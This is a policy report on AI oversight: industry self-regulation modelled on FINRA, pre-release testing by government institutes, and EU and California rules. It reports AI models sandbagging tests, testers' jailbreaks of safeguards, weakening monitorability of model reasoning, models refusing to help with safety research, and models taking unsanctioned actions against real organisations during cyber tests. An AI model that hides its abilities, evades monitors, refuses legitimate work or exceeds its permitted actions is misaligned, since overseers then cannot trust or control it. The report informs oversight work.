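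The SEC regularly examines FINRA. According to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, must review the SEC's oversight every three years.

FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. Public governors therefore outnumber industry ones but lack a majority. They cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, though they may have had one in the past. The current ones include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley. *FINRA Governance Review*, from PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, proposed an alternative list of public governors to make the board more independent.

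Opinions differ on how strict FINRA is. It imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA (2026) explains that it budgets for no income from fines, so that it does not need to punish anyone to pay its bills. But it also gave its members $150 million in rebates for 2025, about twice what it fined them (FINRA, 2026). ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported a law firm's count of 431 disciplinary actions that year, down from 552. That fall is hard to interpret because such figures leave out cases resolved informally, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

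The critics have more specific evidence. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thought its fines were too low because some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, identified at least 13 firms that it thought qualified.

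### The nuclear industry's version

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Thomas points out that direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the accident, and that no government agency supervises INPO. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each member's plants. Chief executives see how their plants compare, but INPO does not publish the grades.

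INPO has no power to close a plant. Its influence comes partly from embarrassment among peers and partly from fear that another accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them. Insurers also take its assessments into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate government regulator, can shut a plant down, so an operator that ignores its peers risks tougher action from the government.

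FINRA can enforce its rules because it can bar brokers from trading. An AI industry body without legal powers would have to rely on the kind of pressure INPO puts on nuclear operators. AI developers share a reputation to some degree, but no American agency licenses their models as the nuclear regulator licenses plants. Most electric utilities in 1979 also had local monopolies, so they could share safety knowledge without losing customers to one another, whereas Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers.

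### What Hassabis proposed

In April 2026 Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, argued for a supervised AI self-regulator. Google adopted the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which attracted far more attention.

Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. Any organisation whose model passed the threshold would become a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it published the model's weights. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

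At first, these laboratories would voluntarily share each new model for review up to 30 days before release. Under Hassabis's wording, a company could hand over a model three days before launch, whereas Kahn wrote "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger commitment. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. They would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security.

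Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", no one could deploy a model in the United States unless it had passed. Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the assessment had met that standard, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw the practical case for starting voluntarily but called for a clear and precise plan for making the tests compulsory.

The laboratories would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model on them. A model trained to refuse known questions about viruses might still answer new ones. Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every three months.

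The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories "if deemed necessary". This is the most powerful part of the proposal and the least developed, with no trigger, no voting rule and no way to deal with a laboratory that refuses. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that he wanted most board members to be independent and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

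Google's June paper proposes a milder start, in which independent auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own safety framework. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report, which would go confidentially to the self-regulator. Tests of the models against common standards would come later. Both versions cover the release of models, but Thomas would also require tests for models that developers use only internally.

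### From the White House to a private plan

Many in the industry had reasons to welcome formal rules that summer. In June the government had restricted Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who usually opposes AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

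Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would have reported to the SEC. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

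OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself or leave this to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members thought had too few resources. For its leadership, the group was considering former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati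 Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, among others, but had not yet approached everyone on the list.

Five days later, at the White House, the three companies signed the Joint Commitment, promising regular meetings on standards. No report of the Authority's launch had appeared by early December, and the September accounts were still the fullest description of the plan.

| Feature of FINRA | In the Authority's plan? | What journalists reported in September 2026 |
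|---|---|---|
| Common written rules | Yes | Standards for testing, incident reports and carrying out safety promises |
| Control over who may practise | Partly | It would accredit auditors. FINRA's exams cover the people who sell securities |
| Compulsory membership | No | No law obliges a developer to join. Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of assessments |
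| A government supervisor | No | The companies would proceed without one |
| Appeals to an agency, then a court | No | No agency would hear them |
| Legal protection for cooperation between rivals | No | No statute provides it |
| Examinations of members | Undecided | The group was still debating whether the Authority should run tests |
| Fines and expulsion | Undecided | The plan set out no enforcement powers |
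| Public governors on at least half the board | Undecided | The group was discussing leaders, and had published no rule on seats |
| Secure funding from members | Undecided | The companies had published no budget or fee |

The four missing legal features are harder to add than the others because the companies can't create them on their own. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a US constitutional principle, a private body's rules cannot have the force of law unless a government agency approves them. On its own, the Authority could expel a member for breaking its rules, but it couldn't stop that company from releasing its model.

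### Five design problems

In a July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, published before the White House draft stalled, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set out five problems that a FINRA for AI would have to solve. Nguyen was previously chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, the standards agency. The three wanted the new body to exist and were trying to get its design right.

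**Independence.** The comparison with credit ratings is about who pays the rating agencies. Before 2008, banks packaged home loans into bonds and paid agencies to judge how safe the bonds were. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. Many top-rated bonds lost much of their value when borrowers stopped paying.

Developers couldn't shop around if there were a single AI self-regulator, so the comparison is weaker in that respect. But a developer could leave a voluntary body. If three companies shared a budget of $90 million equally, one departure would cost the body $30 million, and its staff would know this when they wrote an unwelcome finding. A broker can't threaten FINRA in this way without giving up its business. Outside directors help only partly, since their own interests may change. In a second article, *Designing a FINRA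 for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggests collecting the money from companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would reduce each developer's influence, but Congress would have to impose the charge.

Unlike FINRA's examinations, tests of advanced AI models could produce state secrets. A report describing how a model broke into a power company's network would be useful to any attacker, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. The body might become a branch of the intelligence agencies if it handed them everything, but if it avoided dangerous subjects, the country might first learn of a threat from an enemy. The three authors propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials, with the boundaries settled before the first secret finding. A private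 authority would still need government cooperation, because only the government can give its staff security clearances.

**Legitimacy.** To win the trust of other countries and the public, the authors would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for work on issues such as privacy. Google hopes other countries will automatically accept approvals from the self-regulator it proposes, which seems optimistic when they would have no say in it. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises a similar worry about the scope of the rules, arguing that Google's plan helps define what counts as an AI problem.

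The three authors say companies should promise money and access for several years in the same agreement, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. The access should include unreleased models. Staff will be expensive. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so 50 would cost about $50 million a year, while the Frontier Model Forum's entire revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Borrowing employees from the laboratories would be cheaper, but they would be judging the work of their past and future colleagues. The authors therefore want scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to make evaluation a separate profession.

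Because the science of testing is unsettled and models change after they pass, the paper recommends certifying a company's procedures, monitoring continuously, and stating openly that early results are provisional. Hassabis wants a test that a model must pass, which requires much more confidence in the tests. But a company can follow every certified procedure and still miss the danger, which is also the weakness of ISO/IEC 42001. A new body could reasonably begin by requiring good procedures and publishing test results with their uncertainties, and later set pass marks for the dangers it can measure best.

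Their main remedy is to split the work and its funding three ways. Only funders outside the industry would pay to define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing software and equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. The authors suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

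This would be better than relying on a few independent directors, because a company could not weaken the definition of safety by threatening to withdraw funding. Some conflicts of interest would remain because the evaluators would still depend on the companies for access. The article also doesn't identify a donor for the neutral money. Under the reported plan for the Authority, by contrast, three developers would found the body that would write the specifications.

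### The accounting alternative

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, agrees that someone independent should write the standard, but doubts that a government supervisor would help. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the heads of almost every federal agency at will, so a regulator would answer to the White House. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis offers accounting as a better example.

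In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and the profession ran it for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. In 2001 the standard-setters became independent of the industry that funded them. They worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. For AI, a similar board would write the requirements and trained auditors would check that each laboratory had met them.

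Gadinis's history is a good argument against letting developers write their own standards, and it also shows how much the reform depended on government. The club changed because the SEC had something the club wanted, and the change took 28 years. Accountants also began with centuries of practice in measuring profits and debts, while AI evaluators have had only a few years.

Thomas reads the same Supreme Court decision differently. He argues that if every agency is political, a self-regulator's own board becomes the best protection against sudden policy changes, provided the president cannot remove its members. He would keep a government supervisor but limit the subjects on which it could rewrite rules, and he would let courts settle disputes. He thinks a supervisor is necessary because the easiest course for an industry body is to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. He wants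 the supervisor to be able to demand a new rule by a deadline and write one itself if the response is inadequate.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Three developers that adopted a common format for incident reports would probably run little legal risk, since industries often share technical standards. But if they agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat them as an ordinary cartel holding back products, even if they were sincerely concerned about safety.

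Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of such cases may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation, including joint testing. In 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, submitted comments in May. Guidance would help companies judge the risk, but it would not bind a court in a private lawsuit. FINRA has less of this problem because Congress wrote its role into law.

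The history of brokers also shows why self-regulation by competitors raises legal concerns. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were found to have avoided quoting many prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, and the SEC responded by requiring that organization to give the public seats on its board.

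Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. His company competes with them, but the concern is fair, because the Authority would set the benchmarks that determine whose models need assessment. It could choose a threshold that burdens a new rival or exempts a founder's product. Thomas thinks compliance costs would matter little compared with the billions of dollars that frontier models cost, but he would still let the government supervisor control the threshold.

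### What would make members obey?

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it "not viable" because it would inevitably create conflicts of interest. Supporters can point out that the alternative in 2026 was often no binding rule at all. Thomas adds that a body with perhaps a dozen members could watch each one more closely than FINRA can watch thousands of brokers, and that developers would want it to scrutinise their rivals. But with so few members, each would have great political influence, and expelling one would remove a large part of the body's income.

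Thomas suggests a way to begin before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with protection from antitrust suits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would approve the resulting standards, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that followed them. This would provide much of what the Authority lacks, but it needs a willing president, and on 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

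The founders could give the Authority some power by contract without waiting for him. They could agree to pay fees for five years even if they leave, give the Authority access to their internal models, and let it publish a failed assessment without their consent. A court could enforce those terms against any company that signed, but not against developers that never joined.

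## What can governments learn about a model before its release?

Two government bodies had already tested dozens of models while the companies were still planning their Authority. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside Britain's technology ministry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. Neither has a legal right to see a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

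The British government gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023. Its early recruits included more than 30 technical staff, among them senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to UK AISI. The American body started with far less, as Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. It was then called the US AI Safety Institute, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. (By late 2026 NIST had begun to call it CAISSI. The federal government had officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" that September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).)

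UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. These figures don't show which body has done more, because CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times.

### How a test runs

Government testing of a model begins with an agreement with its developer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. All five let the government examine models before and after release. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Meta had still not signed in late June, when the White House was pressing it to do so.

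The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often to a version with reduced or no safeguards. If a model with its usual safeguards refuses to write an attack program, testers learn that the refusal works, but not what someone who stole the weights could make the model do. They can test the protected version separately to see how hard it is to get around the safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some tests happen in classified settings.

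The tests cover hacking, chemistry, biology and whether a model behaves as its developer intended. UK AISI has also experimented with ways to detect "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

Testers report their findings to the developer, which then decides what to fix. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before the launch, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. This is some of the best public evidence that voluntary testing makes models safer, although other weaknesses may remain.

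AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so is getting harder. Its testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on many kinds of request, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The improvement is good for the public, but it also means that testers need more time with each new model.

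### What the public gets to see

AISI publishes trends across many models, some individual studies and much of its testing software. CAISI used to publish evaluations too, but administration officials told it to stop in June 2026, according to press reports summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser asking them to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

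CAISI did publish again that summer, on Chinese models. One of these assessments, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint evaluation with UK AISI of a model from Moonshot AI. The company had put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to release its weights for download by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

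In the first test, Kimi K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

In the second test, Kimi K3 had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model at hacking, averaged 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

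The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the simulated network had no human defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the final objective. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, and they had no agreement with its developer, as they would have had with an American one.

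In a study published in April 2026, AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. It confirmed no sabotage, according to Nexairi, but an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Open refusal is much less worrying than secret sabotage, but a laboratory that plans to use a model for safety work would want to know in advance that it might refuse.

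### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a second route for testing, led by the security agencies. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified tests for hacking ability. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies must consult NIST about the programme as a whole, but the order does not mention CAISI.

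Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model next. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. The public launch could come later, although news reports often described the 30 days as the period just before it.

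Whether the order covers a model depends only on the model's hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This is narrower than a ban on such controls, because another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

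### Two interventions in June

Anthropic's Fable 5 went through government testing before its launch on 9 June. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government still ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 from everyone.

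Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested on the same tasks could write the same demonstration, including its own small and much older Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little capability away from attackers.

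The government may have had another reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. That suspicion would explain a rule about nationality better than the jailbreak does. The government did not publish the order, so outsiders could not check either explanation.

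The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports, as the department has often done for chips going to China. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) raised the open question of whether export law can also control who merely uses a model.

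Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought well of the old safeguards, its findings were probably not the reason for the order.

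In the second intervention, two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

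Officials disagreed about whether the government had approved the releases. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A week later, a White House official said of OpenAI's release that "no such permission is required or granted," as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official was right that the executive order did not require permission. But OpenAI had good reason to treat the government's request as more than advice, because it came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest products overnight.

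### A framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the start of August. The White House did not immediately explain which measurements it would use or how it would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Officials discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia the next day and had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

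The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the government has tested under the order, or whether any developer has refused.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but the government could still publish the list of participating companies, the length of each test and the steps that follow a bad result. None of this would help anyone break into a computer, and smaller developers need it to know whether their next model might be covered.

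### Institutes in other countries

Ten governments, including the European Commission, Kenya, Japan and Singapore, formed an international network of AI safety institutes at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and has published a list of good practices and open questions for testing, according to NIST. It has no authority over developers or its own members. Some members also work in pairs. In mid-2026, UK AISI announced a joint statement with Germany and an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart.

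The British and American institutes have worked together most closely. In late 2024 they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, and the Kimi K3 assessment continued that work. Joint tests spare a developer from answering the same questions twice, and two teams are more likely to notice a mistake than one. A country with few experts can also use the results.

The American turn towards secrecy may leave British testers unable to see a classified benchmark, so the two governments could reach different conclusions about the same model without knowing why. The June order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception even for the British officials who had helped test Fable 5.

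### When a model is harder to watch

Developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI. A second model, called a monitor, reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and blocks steps that look harmful. AISI warned in May 2026 that this oversight was likely to weaken, and then used its pre-release tests to track the properties that the oversight depends on. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

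Testing before release is less reliable when a model's written reasoning reveals less. That reasoning is useful to a tester with only a few weeks, because it may show that the model has recognised a test or considered hiding an ability. Otherwise, testers have to infer these things from behaviour, which takes many more attempts. Good results are then weaker evidence, as is a developer's assurance that its monitors will catch whatever the testers missed.

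The report also gives a reason to have such institutes. AISI could see the change because it had early access to successive new models and looked for the same properties in each. A customer or an academic who gets a model only after its release would have noticed the change later.

The tests can go wrong, so a government that asks for models without safeguards has to be able to contain them. In August AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and that it had changed its procedures as a result (MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026)).

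### Should testers have the power to punish?

AISI and CAISI test only the models that developers give them, for as long as the developers allow, and cannot stop a release whatever they find. Even when they find a problem, there may be too little time to fix it before release. Repairing one narrow bypass in Fable 5 took 18 days, including negotiations with the government. If testers had 30 days before a planned release and found a similar problem after day 12, the developer would have to work faster or delay the release to fix it first.

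The effect of the institutes' dependence on developers is harder to measure. An institute that embarrassed a developer would risk losing access to that developer's next model, even if UK AISI is right that developers keep cooperating because of the quality of its tests. Neither institute has described a case in which this risk changed what it wrote, but the public would be unlikely to hear of one.

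A good argument against the usual remedy, giving testers legal powers, is that developers show more to people who cannot punish them. The fixes to GPT-5 came from a tester with no power to demand them. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences. An AI developer that feared a fine might likewise hand over a model only with its safeguards on, or send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers.

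But a pilot who reports a mistake loses little, while a developer that reports a dangerous ability may lose weeks of sales. Developers' goodwill is therefore least dependable for the most serious findings. The United States also does little to separate testing from punishment. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary reportedly issued the order against Anthropic, so a developer that shows CAISI a weakness now has to consider who else in the department will hear about it.

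The companies have moved towards accepting mandatory oversight. By July the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went furthest, calling for a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened. Anthropic protested against the June order, but wrote that the government should be able to stop unsafe launches through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

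Lawmakers could make access compulsory without making testers responsible for punishing developers. A law could require developers of the most capable models to give testers a fixed period with each one, with the safeguards off and on, and more time if a repair needs checking. Testers would discuss ordinary weaknesses with the developer in confidence. They would report findings above a severity threshold, written down in advance, to a separate regulator with the power to delay the release. Developers would have less reason to hide minor problems, and the decision on a major one would no longer depend on an improvised order or the developer's willingness to wait.

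## Which regulators can compel AI developers to act?

The British and American testing institutes depend on developers' consent, but some regulators can act without it. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model and can fine the developer a share of its revenue. Chinese regulators check a chatbot before the public can use it. California and New York mainly require developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents.

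### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act requires every supplier of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others (European Commission, 2025). California's threshold is 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would fall under the EU's heavier duties but outside California's law.

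The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the duty to assess risks covers those from developing a model as well as from selling or using it.

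A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few with systemic-risk models. Developers can sign the code or prove compliance another way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission, although Meta refused in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing can also help a developer later, because the Commission must consider its commitments under the code when setting a fine.

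### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, documents and access to a model for evaluation. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may then "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Ignoring such a request is itself grounds for a fine. If the developer offers its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

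The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear the developer's side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

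The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It first used its formal powers on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office asked providers for information under the heading "Simple request for information", with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models. Mätzler's firm represents such providers and had found the Office very cooperative until then.

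In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models' use. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Commission's response that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers. No public report describes the AI Office fining a developer or having a model withdrawn.

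Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. The Commission's best reply is that the duty to assess risk includes risks from development. An explanatory passage in the Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, likewise tells developers to report serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

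The exclusion seems decisive if the developer never releases the model, but weaker if the developer later sells it, because the test was then part of developing a product that the Act covers. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and a formal investigation could bring the question before it.

The Office has other limits. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

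### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. For each new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

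- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. (Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.)

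Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and provide monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

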